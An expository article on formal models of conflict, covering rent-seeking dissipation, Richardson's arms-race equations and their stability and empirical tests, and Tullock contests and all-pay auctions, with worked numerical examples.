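# Formal models of arms races, appropriation and rent-seeking waste

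## What does it mean for rivals to dissipate a prize?

Formal models of conflict describe mathematically what happens when several parties want the same thing and can spend resources to get it. The parties may be states that arm against each other, firms that lobby for a monopoly, or litigants who hire lawyers. Economists and scholars of war developed these models largely independently during the twentieth century, and the models rest on quite different assumptions. In most models, however, much of one side's spending only cancels the other's.

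Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100. Each spends 25 trying to win it, and neither gets that 25 back, win or lose. Because they spend equally, each has an even chance. The winner ends up 75 better off and the loser 25 worse off, so together they gain only 50. They have dissipated half the prize without either gaining an advantage, since their chances would also have been even if both had spent nothing.

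The prize, written V, is what the rivals compete for. Economists often call it a rent, meaning a return above what its recipient could earn elsewhere. A rival's effort, written x, is the resources it spends on winning, which it loses whatever the outcome. A contest success function is a rule that turns the efforts of all rivals into each one's chance of winning. In its simplest form, a rival's chance is its own effort divided by total effort, or 25/50 in the example. Corchón notes in the survey *The theory of contests* that the same fraction can also stand for a share of the prize. A rival who cares only about the average return values a half chance of winning 100 the same as a certain 50, but one who dislikes risk prefers the certain 50. The dissipation ratio is the total effort of all rivals divided by the value of the prize, which in the example is 50/100, or 0.5. At a ratio of 1, the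 rivals have fully dissipated the prize.

Both rivals would do better if each spent less than 25, but each would then gain by spending more than the other. Suppose they agreed to spend only 5 each. The chances would still be even, and each could expect 50 − 5 = 45 instead of 25. But either rival could break the agreement and spend 17, which would raise its chance to 17/22, about 77 percent, and its expected return to about 60. An agreement to spend nothing would be even less stable, because the smallest outlay would take the whole prize. When both spend 25, neither gains by changing its spending. Going up to 30 lowers a rival's expected return from 25 to about 24.5, and going down to 20 lowers it to about 24.4. A set of choices is called a Nash equilibrium when no rival can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is a prediction about what rivals do when each decides separately, and does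 not imply that they like the result.

### Waste and transfer

The dissipation ratio counts what the rivals spend, but whether society loses the same amount depends on where the spending goes. If both rivals give their 25 to the official who awards the prize, the money is simply transferred. The official is 50 richer, the rivals are together 50 poorer, and no labor or materials have been used up. If each rival instead spends the 25 on lobbyists, the lobbyists are paid too, but the hours they work can't be used for anything else. Society loses what they would otherwise have produced.

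The jurist Posner (1974), in *The Social Costs of Monopoly and Regulation*, applied the distinction to television licences. At the time, the American regulator awarded a licence to the applicant who made the best case in a formal hearing, and every applicant paid to make its case. An auction would replace much of that spending with a payment from the winner, which uses up very few real resources. Posner conceded that bidders might spend real resources on rigging the auction, and thought legal penalties would be needed to deter them.

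Tollison holds in *The economic theory of rent seeking* (2012) that a bribe is technically not part of the cost of rent seeking, because it only transfers money. But Krueger had argued in *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* (1974) that the prospect of bribes on top of a salary makes official posts worth competing for. People will study longer to obtain the required credentials, or stay unemployed while they try for an appointment. Not every official has to be corrupt for this to happen, as long as the prospect of gain draws in more candidates than there are posts. Posner took the same view.

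Both positions can be right, because they concern different stages. In the example, the 50 paid in bribes is a transfer when it changes hands, but it is also a new prize. If two candidates compete for the official's post under the same rule as before, each will spend 12.5 on winning it, so 25 of the 50 will be spent on study and waiting. If competition for posts is fierce enough to dissipate the whole 50, bribery saves nothing and only moves the waste from lobbying to the competition for posts. How much a switch from lobbying to bribery saves is therefore an empirical question that depends on how people come to hold the posts.

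Effort can also produce something of value. If a lobbyist takes a regulator to dinner, Tollison notes, the dinner's value to the regulator must be subtracted from the social cost. Posner's example was the airlines of his day, which competed on service because their fares were regulated. Passengers got some benefit from the better service, though less than it cost to provide. Corchón separates contests that yield nothing useful, such as a fight over monopoly rights, from those that yield something useful, such as a competition for a research prize, where a planner may even want to subsidise the effort. When effort is useful, a dissipation ratio of 0.5 means that less than half the prize's value is wasted.

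It can also understate the waste, because it leaves out damage to the prize and costs to third parties. In Posner's example, a thief takes three radios and drops one on the way out, so the waste includes the destroyed radio as well as the time he spent on the theft.

Defensive spending is harder to classify as waste, because the answer depends on what it is compared with. A lock would produce nothing in a world without thieves, but where there are thieves it makes property more useful by protecting it. On Tollison's view, the lock counts as waste only if there is some feasible way to free the resources that went into it. The same doubt applies to a state's defensive weapons. Calling them waste means comparing the actual world with one in which nobody needs them, and a model can describe such a world without showing that it is achievable.

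### The origin of the idea

Economists came to these questions through a puzzle about monopoly. Tullock (2008), in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, first published in 1967, starts from studies that had found almost no harm from monopolies and tariffs. Tullock (2003), in *The Origin Rent-Seeking Concept*, cites one estimate that put the harm from monopoly in the United States at 0.07 percent of national product.

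The figures were small because the studies counted only the loss to people who stopped buying when the price rose. Suppose a good costs 10 to make and 100 people buy it at that price. A monopolist raises the price to 12, and 90 people keep buying. The 10 who stop lose what the good was worth to them above its old price, about 1 each on average, or 10 in all. Economists called this the deadweight loss and treated it as the whole social cost. The other 90 buyers pay 2 more each, 180 in all, but economists excluded this money as a transfer because the monopolist receives it.

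Tullock replied that the 180 is a prize, and that firms will spend resources to get it. A firm that could earn a monopoly profit of $100 if its competitors left the industry, and that can drive them out for $99, will spend the $99. Proper accounts will then show a profit of $1, so a statistician who searches for monopoly profits will find almost nothing, although the firm spent $99 to create the monopoly. Tullock was most interested in spending to secure government protection, and he also included what consumers might spend trying to block it.

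Theft is the clearest example. If a thief takes $100, the victim is $100 poorer and the thief $100 richer, so total wealth is unchanged. But the thief has used time and tools on the job, and the victim has paid for locks. Hillman and Long (2017), in *Rent Seeking*, stress that thieves compete to be the one who succeeds, and that the loss has already happened by the time the money changes hands. Unsuccessful thieves therefore add to the social loss, as do householders who buy locks but are never robbed. Tullock (1971), in *The Cost of Transfers*, extended this reasoning to charity, bargaining, government redistribution and war.

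Economists did not accept the idea at first. Three journals rejected the 1967 paper, two on the grounds that it was wrong and one on the grounds that its ideas were already well known.

Krueger, who did not know of Tullock's article, arrived at the same theory seven years later and gave it its current name, rent-seeking. She studied licences to import goods under a quota. Firms build plant they do not need when governments hand out licences in proportion to capacity. Too many small firms apply when every applicant gets an equal share. When officials decide case by case, businessmen travel to the capital and hire the officials' relatives. In her model, people leave farming to seek licences until the average earnings of licence-holders and licence-seekers together fall to the farm wage. The rents then equal exactly the farm wage multiplied by the number of people seeking licences and producing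 nothing, so their value measures the labour lost. She estimated that rents were a substantial share of national income in India and Turkey.

In 1975, Posner made explicit the assumption behind this kind of measurement. He supposed that firms compete for a monopoly until the expected profit from seeking it is zero, and that the cost of seeking it does not rise as more firms join. Ten firms with equal chances at a monopoly worth $1 million will then spend $100,000 each. The winner gains $900,000, but the ten together have spent the full $1 million. Posner thought these costs might have gone unnoticed for so long because most of them were spent on failed attempts.

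Full dissipation is a convenient assumption because nobody keeps good records of lobbying effort, whereas economists can often estimate what a monopoly or a licence is worth. Under Posner's assumption, that value is also an estimate of the total spent pursuing it. Rivalry alone does not imply full dissipation, however. With two rivals and a prize of 100, full dissipation would require each to spend 50 and expect no net gain. Under the simple rule used above, a rival who cut its effort to 20 while the other stayed at 50 would still win two times in seven and expect a net return of about 8.6, so the rivals would not both stay at 50.

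The assumption needs further support, which Posner sought in open entry, since anyone can apply for a patent or a licence. Hillman and Samet (1987), in *Dissipation of contestable rents by small numbers of contenders*, object that connections and inside knowledge may keep most people out. But they find that full dissipation still occurs in the all-pay auction, a contest in which whoever spends the most is certain to win and nobody gets back what they spent. In that contest, even two rivals dissipate the whole prize on average. According to Hillman and Long, Tullock himself came to doubt full dissipation because he saw much less lobbying than the size of the available rents would suggest.

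### Three families of models

The example of 25 and 25 comes from contest models, in which the value of the prize, here V = 100, stays fixed however hard the rivals compete. Someone has created a monopoly or a licence worth V, and the model predicts how much effort the rivals put into winning it. The natural result is the dissipation ratio, which may change when more rivals enter or when the rule for choosing the winner becomes stricter. The effort uses resources from outside the model, and the model doesn't show what else those resources could have produced.

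Guns-versus-butter models fill this gap by letting the rivals produce the prize themselves. Each rival divides a stock of resources, R, between arms (guns) and useful production (butter), and the arms determine how the rivals' combined production is shared. Suppose that each of two rivals has 100 and puts 30 into arms. That leaves 140 to divide instead of 200. The dissipation ratio is no longer the best measure, because spending on arms also shrinks the prize it is divided by. The 60 spent on arms is 43 percent of the 140 that remains but 30 percent of the 200 that was possible. The second figure measures how much poorer the rivals have made themselves, and it cannot be calculated from a contest with a fixed prize. The two kinds of model are still closely related, since Corchón's general definition of a contest already allows the size of the prize to depend on the rivals' actions.

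Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist who turned to the study of war, wrote the oldest of these models, a set of equations for arms races in which there is no prize. Each state follows a reaction rule under which it arms faster the more its rival has armed and more slowly the heavier its own burden has become, with a constant term for old grievances. The states do not weigh gains against costs, so there is no Nash equilibrium to find. Without a V to divide total effort by, the equations also cannot show what share of a prize an arms race consumes. The example of 25 and 25 gives the equilibrium but leaves out how the rivals reach it, or whether they would. Richardson's equations follow spending over time and can show whether it levels off, and at what level, or keeps growing.

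## When does an arms race settle, and when does it run away?

Richardson, a Quaker, began writing equations for the causes of war while serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Smith (2020) recounts in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* that the equations captured a common view of that war. Lord Grey, Britain's foreign secretary when it began, later blamed it on armaments and held that when one side arms, the other must too.

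The equations describe how the arms of two states, x and y, change over time:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

In the first equation, dx/dt is the rate at which the first state's arms grow or shrink. The term ky is its reaction to the rival's arms, −ax is the fatigue that its own arms cause, and g is its grievance. The grievance would remain even if neither side had any arms, and it is negative when the state is content. The second equation describes the rival in the same way, with coefficients l, b and h. Smith's example of a reaction is Britain's policy before 1914 of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined.

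Arms stop changing when both rates are zero. The first equation then gives x = (ky + g)/a and the second gives y = (lx + h)/b. Putting the second into the first gives the level at which the first state's arms can rest:

x* = (bg + kh)/(ab − kl)

The rival's level is y* = (ah + lg)/(ab − kl).

The states reach these levels only if ab is greater than kl. To see why, suppose the second state acquires one extra unit of arms. The first state responds by raising its own arms by k/a units. The second state then adds l/b units for each unit of that rise, or kl/(ab) units in all. If ab exceeds kl, this fraction is below 1, so each round of increases is smaller than the one before and the increases die out. If kl exceeds ab, each round is larger than the last and arms grow without limit.

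Suppose both states have a fatigue coefficient of 2 and a grievance of 3 (a = b = 2 and g = h = 3). With k = l = 1, the formula gives (6 + 3)/(4 − 1), so each state's arms settle at 3. With k = l = 1.8, it gives 11.4/0.76, and they settle at 15. With k = l = 2.2, kl is 4.84, which exceeds ab = 4, so they never settle.

| Reaction (k = l) | Level at which each state's arms settle | Years to close half the remaining distance |
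|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.7 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 1.4 |
| 1.8 | 15 | 3.5 |
| 1.9 | 30 | 6.9 |
| 2.2 | None | Never |

The race stays stable until the reaction reaches 2, but it becomes expensive long before that. If neither state reacted to the other, grievance alone would lead each to hold 1.5. A reaction of 1 doubles that level to 3, a reaction of 1.8 raises it to 15, and a reaction of 1.9 raises it to 30. A stable arms race can therefore be ruinous, since stability means only that arms stop growing. Smith distinguishes this kind of stability from strategic stability, and adds that a race without limit could in principle end in bankruptcy instead of war.

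Stable and unstable races also look alike at first. If both states start from zero, each has 2.7 units after one year in a stable race with a reaction of 1.8, and 3.3 in an unstable race with a reaction of 2.2. After five years, each has 9.5 units in the stable race and 25.8 in the unstable one. An observer in the first year would need very good data to tell which race was under way.

The steep climb in cost depends on the assumption that states react to the level of their rival's arms. *A critique of the Richardson equations* (Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues) also studies a version in which each side reacts to changes in the other's level. In that version, arms return to the levels each side would hold on its own, as long as the product of the two reaction coefficients is below 1. One restrained side can therefore offset an aggressive one, and the settled level does not climb as the product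 approaches 1. Which version fits better may vary by case. A navy that counts its rival's ships reacts to a level, while a parliament alarmed by its neighbour's latest budget increase reacts to a change.

### Grievance, fear and rivalry

The grievances g and h help determine the level at which arms settle, but they do not appear in the condition for settling, ab > kl. They add the same amount to the rate of arming whatever the level of arms, so they do not amplify a rise that has already begun. If both grievances double from 3 to 6 in the first example, arms settle at 6 instead of 3, just as quickly.

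By the same logic, goodwill cannot stabilize an unstable race. With the reaction of 2.2 and both states content (g = h = −3), the race now has a balance at 15, but it is unstable. Their arms dwindle if both start below 15 and grow without limit if both start above it, even though neither bears the other any ill will. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* connect this case with Richardson's suspicion that much of what people condemn as aggressive intent (a large g) is really defensiveness (a large k).

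If both states scrap all their arms while their grievances, g and h, are positive, the equations reduce to dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, and both begin to rearm at once. Richardson concluded that permanent peace required settling grievances as well as disarming.

The analysis so far treats grievance as a constant. *Novel estimates of the impact of hostility on the equilibrium stability* (Martynyuk, Stamov and Stamova, 2025) lets hostility vary with the level of arms, in which case it can affect stability. Suppose each unit of the rival's arms adds 0.3 to a state's grievance. A reaction of 1.8 then works like a reaction of 2.1, and a race that would have settled runs away. The claim that grievances do not affect stability is therefore partly a matter of definition, because any hostility that grows with the rival's arms belongs in the reaction term.

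Caspary (1967) objected that states care about relative strength. Two states with 15 units of arms each are no less secure against each other than two with 3 each, so it is unclear why the larger arsenals should cause more alarm. Šiljak's *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race* (1976) builds this objection into a general model in which multiplying every state's arms by the same number leaves the pressure to arm unchanged. The states move towards a fixed ratio of arms, but that ratio is compatible with any overall level. Caspary's assumption may be more realistic, but a model that uses it cannot predict how much the states will spend.

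Richardson also considered a version in which each state reacts to the gap between its rival's arms and its own. That race always settles, however strong the rivalry, because a state that catches up has no further reason to react. In the example, two identical states would settle at 1.5 each, as if neither had a rival. Richardson thought that this kind of rivalry had some effect, but that it was not an adequate description because arms races do occur. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a race climbing towards a high but stable level is also an arms race to people living through it. The first years of the example show how hard it is to tell such a race from one that grows without limit.

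### More than two states

Adding a third state can make an arms race run away even if any two of the states would settle on their own. With a = 2 and g = 3 as before, suppose each state reacts to each rival with a coefficient of k = 1.2. Any two states alone would each settle at an arms level of 3.75. With three, each state faces two rivals, so its combined reaction coefficient is 2.4, which exceeds the fatigue coefficient of 2, and arms grow without limit. For n identical states, the race is stable only if a exceeds (n − 1)k.

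Šiljak gives the general condition for an arms race to settle when the states differ. There must be a positive weight for each state such that its own fatigue, multiplied by its weight, exceeds the weighted sum of the reactions its arms provoke in all the others. He used the condition to study alliances, in which, as Richardson described them, the reaction between allies falls to zero. Removing reactions never makes the condition harder to meet, so an alliance cannot destabilise a stable race. It also tends to lower the level at which every state's arms settle, including states outside the alliance.

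In the three-state example, an alliance between two of the states stops the runaway growth. The allies settle at about 8.6 each and the outsider at about 11.8. But Šiljak's result assumes that the outsider does not become more fearful when its rivals combine, and the usual worry about alliances is that they alarm the states left out. If the outsider's reaction to each ally rises from 1.2 to 1.7, the race runs away again. The theorem's stability condition can still show how much that reaction could rise before this happens.

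A third party can also dampen a conflict. Beckmann and colleagues model a peacekeeper who becomes more involved as hostility between the other two parties grows, and whose involvement reduces that hostility. With the coefficients they chose, hostility rises and falls in a regular cycle, without settling or running away. They also simulated a broader model, with randomly drawn coefficients, in which each of three parties can hold a different attitude towards each of the others. In a typical set of 100 trials, only 13 settled. That figure depends on the range from which they drew the coefficients, so it is not an estimate of how often real three-way conflicts settle. It does show that little of the simple two-state result holds once relations become more complicated.

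### Slow reactions

Richardson's states respond instantly, whereas real ones need time to gather intelligence, pass budgets and build weapons. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, examine a version in which each state responds to the arms that both sides held some time earlier. Even if ab exceeds kl, the race now settles only if this lag is shorter than

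π/(4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)], where D = ab − kl.

For the example with k = l = 1, D is 3 and the critical lag is π/6, or about half a year. At that lag, the arms of the two states swing in opposite directions, with a full cycle of about two years. With a longer lag, the swings grow, because each state is working from old figures and so keeps building after it should have stopped, then cuts too far. Faria and Martynyuk also correct an earlier analysis by Hill, which put the critical lag three times too high, at more than a year and a half in this example.

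Once the system loses stability, the outcome depends on how hostility changes as arsenals grow. In the paper's interpretation, the two states can end up in a lasting cycle of build-up and relaxation if hostility grows more slowly at high levels of arms, and the race can run away if hostility grows faster. These are mathematical possibilities that the paper does not test against any actual rivalry.

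The half-year limit also reflects the large coefficients in the example. If every rate were a tenth as large, the limit would be about five years. More important, a lag destabilises the race only if states respond late to their own arms as well as their rival's. If a state learned late about its rival but adjusted at once to its own burden, no lag would destabilise a race in which ab exceeds kl. The danger in this model therefore comes from a state's slowness in correcting its own spending, for example because of long procurement contracts, and better intelligence about the rival would not by itself remove it.

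### The spending before 1914

Richardson tested his equations on European defence budgets from the years before the First World War, treating France and Russia as one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary as the other. Because the two alliances were similar in size, he gave them equal reaction and fatigue coefficients. Adding the two equations then implies that the yearly rise in total spending should increase linearly with the total.

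The lecture notes reproduce his figures. The four powers together spent £199.2 million in 1909, followed by 204.8, 214.9, 238.7 and 289.0 million in 1913. The yearly rises were 5.6, 10.1, 23.8 and 50.3 million. Plotted against the average total for each pair of consecutive years, the rises lie close to a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. On Richardson's assumptions the slope equals k − a, so the reaction was stronger than the fatigue and the race was unstable.

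The line implies no growth at a total of about £195 million. Richardson had redefined x and y as each side's defence spending minus its exports to the other side, so that trade counted as cooperation. He read the £195 million as the defence spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset. Actual spending in 1909 was slightly higher.

The fit is impressive, but it comes from a line with two adjustable numbers drawn through four points. Adding the equations together also hides the interaction they describe, so Richardson's total can't show what caused the growth. Smith points out that steady proportional growth could equally come from pressures inside each country, such as its arms industry, or from both sides reacting to a third party.

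The budgets fit the model badly on a stricter check, the gap in spending between the two alliances. With equal coefficients, the gap should approach a constant, changing by less each year. Instead, the Franco-Russian lead widened by £2.6 million, then £6.7 million, then £10.6 million, before narrowing by £6.9 million in 1913, when German spending jumped. A model with unequal coefficients might fit better, but five years of data are very few for estimating them.

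### Later tests

Later researchers mostly estimated the equations directly, looking for evidence that one state's arms respond to the other's. In a review, Smith concludes that there is only limited evidence over time for stable equations of Richardson's kind. One of the better cases is India and Pakistan, whose military spending showed some signs of a stable process of action and reaction between 1962 and 1997. That process seems to have broken down afterwards, at about the time both became nuclear powers. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that other studies of the pair disagree on whether an arms race exists. *Evidence of asymmetric cointegration between the military expenditures of India and Pakistan* (2008) reports a long-run but asymmetric link between the two countries' spending.

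The results for Greece and Turkey are no stronger, although the two have been rivals for generations. Sola, Spagnolo and Smith (2000), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Regime-Switching in the Greek-Turkish Arms Race*, note that intensive regression work had found little evidence of a Richardson race. They instead used a repeated game in which each country chooses a high or a low share of military spending. Dunne, Nikolaidou and Smith (2005), in *Is there an Arms Race between Greece and Turkey?*, found that the two countries' spending moved together over the long run, but not in the way Richardson's equations require.

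A negative result of this kind is hard to interpret, because the equations do not specify what x and y measure. A researcher has to choose between total spending, its share of national income and a count of weapons. Comparing spending across countries requires an exchange rate, and Smith reports that the estimates can be quite sensitive to the rate chosen. The researcher must also decide how quickly states react and what other influences to include. Last year's spending usually predicts this year's so well that it leaves little for the rival's arms to explain. A test may therefore fail because Richardson's theory is wrong or because of any of these choices. A researcher who wants to find an arms race can also keep changing these choices until the estimates show one.

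Even a good estimate of the coefficient a can be ambiguous, because the same equation results whether a measures fatigue, as Richardson intended, the speed at which a state moves towards a planned level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia. The coefficients may also change when governments or technologies do, in which case there is no single value to find. Smith, Dunne and Nikolaidou (2000), in *The econometrics of arms races*, count this among the main difficulties, along with the role of expectations, since a state may arm against what it thinks its rival will have in five years.

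*Determining Military Expenditures* (Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith, 2009) gets around the shortage of data by covering many countries at once, for the years 1988 to 2003. Such data can show how countries respond on average to the spending of others, but not whether a particular race is stable, because that depends on the coefficients of the states involved.

Beckmann and colleagues tested the equations on the war between Ethiopia and Eritrea from May 1998 to May 2000, which they chose because outside powers did not play a decisive part. They used GDELT, a large database of events that scores each action from −10 to 10 for its effect on relations between the two sides. The daily scores represented changes in hostility, and their running total represented its level. The researchers then used Granger causality tests to check whether past values of one series helped to predict another. They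 did this for the war itself and for roughly three years on either side of it.

Each side's accumulated hostility helped predict the other side's daily actions, as the reaction term requires. But a side's own accumulated hostility did not help predict its own later actions in any of the three periods, although the fatigue term requires it to. Without that term, nothing in the model restrains escalation, so Beckmann and colleagues judged the data inconsistent with Richardson's approach.

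This counts against the equations as a general account of hostility more than as an account of arms races. The economist Kenneth Boulding had reinterpreted x and y as hostility, and the test addresses his version. Three major campaigns dominated the scores during the war, and the rainy season restricted vehicle movement, so the timing of attacks depended heavily on planning and weather. The running totals also had to start from an arbitrary zero. Beckmann and colleagues accept that their criticism need not apply to arms races proper.

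### People who do not stop to think

The difficulties so far concern whether the equations describe spending correctly. Even if they did, they could not measure the loss, because they include no prize. In the first example, a rise in the reaction from 1 to 1.8 raises each state's arms from 3 to 15. Neither state has gained on the other, which suggests that the extra 12 units are wasted. But to judge that, we would need to know what the states want and what else they could have bought, and the equations include neither.

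The equations contain no budget either. With a reaction of 2.2, each state would have about 6,000 units after thirty years, and nothing in the model would stop it from paying for them. Fatigue slows the growth of arms but does not represent limited resources. Economists have often added national income to the equations as a stopgap, whereas guns-versus-butter models include a budget from the start.

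Richardson's equations also leave out foresight. A government that understood them would see that each new weapon leads its rival to build more, and would weigh that response against the benefits of building. Richardson knew that his states make no such calculation, and described the equations as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". On this defence, a runaway race is a conditional forecast, meant to give governments a reason to avoid it.

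The defence is reasonable, but it makes the model harder to refute. When India's and Pakistan's spending stopped following the old pattern, a defender could say that nuclear weapons had made both governments think, while a critic could say that the pattern had never been reliable. Some critics reject the idea of action and reaction altogether. Senghaas, whom Smith cites, argued that studies of how individual weapons came about show states following the internal demands of their own armaments policy and responding little to their rivals. If he is right, a government that stopped to think about its rival would still face pressure from its own arms industry.

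## How much do rivals spend to win a fixed prize?

Rivals in a contest model calculate how much effort to make, unlike the states in Richardson's model. Each knows what the prize is worth to it and chooses the effort with the highest expected return, given what the others spend.

In 1980, Tullock proposed the contest success function that most later work uses. A rival that spends x wins with probability

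p = xᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ + … + xₙᵐ)

where the sum covers all n rivals. The exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. With m = 1, the formula is the simple fraction used in the example of 25 and 25, and a rival that spends twice as much as its only opponent wins two times in three. With m = 2 it wins four times in five, and with m = 0.5 about 59 percent of the time. At m = 0, effort makes no difference and the contest is a pure lottery.

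To find the equilibrium, suppose one rival raises its effort by 1 percent. Its own term, xᵐ, grows by about m percent while the other terms stay the same, so its odds of winning, p/(1 − p), improve by m percent. That adds about m × p(1 − p) percentage points to its chance, which is worth m × p(1 − p) × V/100. The extra effort costs x/100. The rival gains by spending more until the two amounts are equal, at

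x = m × p(1 − p) × V

If all the rivals are alike, each has a chance of 1/n. Putting p = 1/n into the equation gives each rival's effort:

x = m(n − 1)V/n²

Together the n rivals spend m(n − 1)V/n, so the dissipation ratio is m(n − 1)/n.

With a prize of 100 and m = 1, two rivals spend 25 each, as in the earlier example. Ten rivals spend 9 each, for a total of 90, and each can expect a net gain of 1. With two rivals and m = 2, each spends 50, so their total spending equals the prize.

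| Number of rivals | Ratio at m = 0.5 | Ratio at m = 1 | Ratio at m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 | No equilibrium with all ten active |
| Very many | Close to 0.50 | Close to 1.00 | No equilibrium with all active |

The formula cannot hold for every m, because a rival can always avoid a loss by spending nothing. Cornes and Hartley (2002), in *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs*, use this fact to show that total spending cannot exceed the prize in a pure equilibrium, where each rival chooses a definite level of effort. If n identical rivals all compete, m therefore cannot exceed n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals, 1.5 for three and about 1.1 for ten.

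With two rivals and m = 3, the formula gives spending of 75 each for an even chance of winning 100. Each would expect to lose 25 and would do better to drop out. But if one dropped out, the other would cut its spending almost to nothing, and the first would then want to return. Above m = 2, no pure equilibrium exists for any number of rivals, because each active rival would need a better than even chance of winning to break even, which no two rivals can have at once.

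When m is between the limit for the whole group and 2, some rivals can stay out. With ten rivals and m = 1.5, there is an equilibrium in which three spend 33.3 each and the other seven spend nothing. A contest may therefore have many more potential competitors than visible ones.

### Cheaper effort

So far each unit of effort has cost one unit of money. Now suppose it costs c. Raising effort by 1 percent then costs cx/100, so the condition for the best choice becomes

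cx = m × p(1 − p) × V

The left side is the money a rival spends, and the right side does not contain the unit cost c. If every rival's unit cost halves, each one doubles its effort and total spending stays the same.

Suppose two litigants dispute a property worth 100, and an hour of legal research costs 1. With m = 1, each buys 25 hours. If the price of an hour falls to 0.5, perhaps because AI does some of the work, each buys 50 hours, so each still spends 25 and still wins half the time.

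If only the first litigant's cost falls, to 0.5 an hour, while the second still pays 1, the first wins two times in three. Each spends 22.2, so total spending falls from 50 to 44.4. The first litigant's expected net gain rises from 25 to 44.4, while the second's falls to 11.1. The second then has a strong reason to adopt the cheaper method too, and once it does, each again expects a net gain of 25. If the method costs something to develop or install, both end up worse off than if neither had adopted it.

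This neutrality depends on a fixed prize and on costs that rise in proportion to effort. It also requires that the rivals' chances depend only on the ratio of their efforts, so that doubling both efforts leaves those chances unchanged.

### When the highest bid always wins

As m rises without limit, even the smallest lead becomes enough to win, and Tullock's contest turns into the all-pay auction. In that auction, no rival can settle on a definite bid. If one bids 40, the other can win with 41, and the first should then bid 42. Once the bids approach 100, one rival does better by dropping out. The other should then cut its bid to almost nothing, and the process starts again.

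Hillman and Samet show that in equilibrium each of two rivals must bid at random, with every amount between 0 and V equally likely. If the prize is 100, a bid of 30 wins 30 percent of the time. It earns 30 on average and costs 30, so its expected net return is zero. The same is true of any other bid up to 100, so neither rival can gain by bidding differently. Each bids 50 on average, so together they spend an average of 100, the full value of the prize.

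The two rivals' total spending varies widely around this average, from 0 to 200. It exceeds the prize half the time and exceeds 150 one time in eight. The winner bids 67 on average and the loser 33, so the winner's average profit of 33 equals the loser's average loss. If two rivals together spend 140 on a prize of 100 in a single contest, that is therefore not evidence that either miscalculated. However, the theory cannot explain overspending on average, which is common in laboratory contests.

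Adding rivals does not change the expected total, so each of n rivals bids V/n on average. But the bids become very uneven. With ten rivals, Hillman and Samet's formula implies that about 60 percent of bids are below 1 percent of the prize's value, and a few large bids account for most of the spending.

Cornes and Hartley cite a result by Baye, Kovenock and de Vries that also covers rivals who randomise their spending in Tullock's contest. These rivals' combined spending can exceed the prize in a particular contest but not on average, again because a rival who expected to lose money would stay out.

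### Unequal rivals

Full dissipation in the all-pay auction requires the rivals to value the prize equally. Hillman and Riley studied contests in which they do not.

Suppose the prize is worth 100 to one rival and 50 to the other. The low-value rival will never bid more than 50, so the high-value rival has no reason to either. In equilibrium, the high-value rival bids a random amount between 0 and 50, with every amount equally likely. The low-value rival stays out half the time and otherwise bids in the same way.

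These choices are best replies to each other. If the high-value rival bids 20, it wins whenever the other stays out and two times in five when the other bids, for an overall chance of 70 percent. Its expected net return is 70 − 20 = 50, as it is for any other bid in the range. If the low-value rival bids 20, it wins two times in five, so its expected winnings of 20 equal the cost of its bid. Its expected net return is therefore zero whether it bids or stays out.

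The high-value rival spends 25 on average and the low-value rival 12.5, for a total of 37.5. If both had valued the prize at 50, they would have spent 50 in total. Making the prize more valuable to one rival reduced total spending here because it discouraged the other from competing.

In this case, value is also lost when the low-value rival wins. This happens a quarter of the time, and that rival values the prize 50 less, so the expected loss is 12.5. Including spending, the total loss is 50 compared with giving the prize to the rival who values it more.

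Inequality has a similar effect in Tullock's contest. With m = 1 and the same two valuations, the rivals spend 22.2 and 11.1, or 33.3 in all, compared with a total of 50 when both value the prize at 100. Two identical rivals would both gain from replacing their contest with a free coin toss, but Corchón shows that the stronger rival prefers the contest when its valuation is more than about 2.4 times the other's. At 250 against 100, it expects a net gain of about 127.6 from the contest and 125 from the coin toss.

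Rivals can also differ in how effective their spending is. Cornes and Hartley find that if one of two rivals gets nine times as much from each unit of spending, the dissipation ratio is only 0.18. This saving usually disappears when there are many rivals of each type, because the most effective ones compete so hard among themselves that the rest drop out, leaving only equally effective rivals.

Even with many competitors, total spending can fall well short of the prize if one rival is much stronger than the rest. Suppose one firm is ten times as effective as each of its competitors and m = 1. In the limit of very many competitors, the strong firm wins 90 percent of the time and spends 9 percent of the prize, while all the others together spend 10 percent. Total dissipation is 19 percent, and adding more weak competitors hardly changes it. Full dissipation therefore requires both open entry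 and several rivals about as strong as the strongest.

### The cost of entering, and the fear of losing

Rivals in Tullock's contest spend less in total when there are few of them, but something must be keeping others out. If that barrier is an entry cost, the total should also include what the entrants paid to enter.

Suppose two rivals compete for 100 with m = 1, so each expects to gain 25. If entering costs 24.9, both still find it worthwhile. A third rival would not enter, because each would then expect to gain only 11.1. The two spend 50 competing and another 49.8 on entry, almost the whole prize. Counting only the spending inside the contest would give a dissipation ratio of 0.5.

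Entry costs do not always bring total spending up to the full value of the prize. With a fee of 12, for example, only two rivals would again enter, and total spending would be 74. But Cornes and Hartley show that the total is usually high. When four identical rivals compete with m = 0.5, they spend 37.5 percent of the prize in the contest and at least 85.5 percent once their entry costs are included. As the fee approaches zero, more rivals enter and the total approaches the whole prize.

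The entry cost may also be the income a rival gives up to compete. Like Krueger's farmers, people in Corchón's model choose between the contest and productive work that pays a fixed return. If the prize is 100, m = 1 and work pays 4, five people enter the contest. Each spends 16 and expects to win 20, for a net gain of 4, the same as from working. They spend 80 in all, and the remaining 20 equals the earnings they gave up. If work pays only 1, ten people enter, and the total loss is 90 in spending plus 10 in earnings.

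These examples make full dissipation more plausible when it counts all the resources used to pursue a prize than when it counts only visible spending. They may also help explain why observed lobbying is so small compared with the rents at stake. But the argument works only if people are free to enter and similar enough to compete for the last bit of profit.

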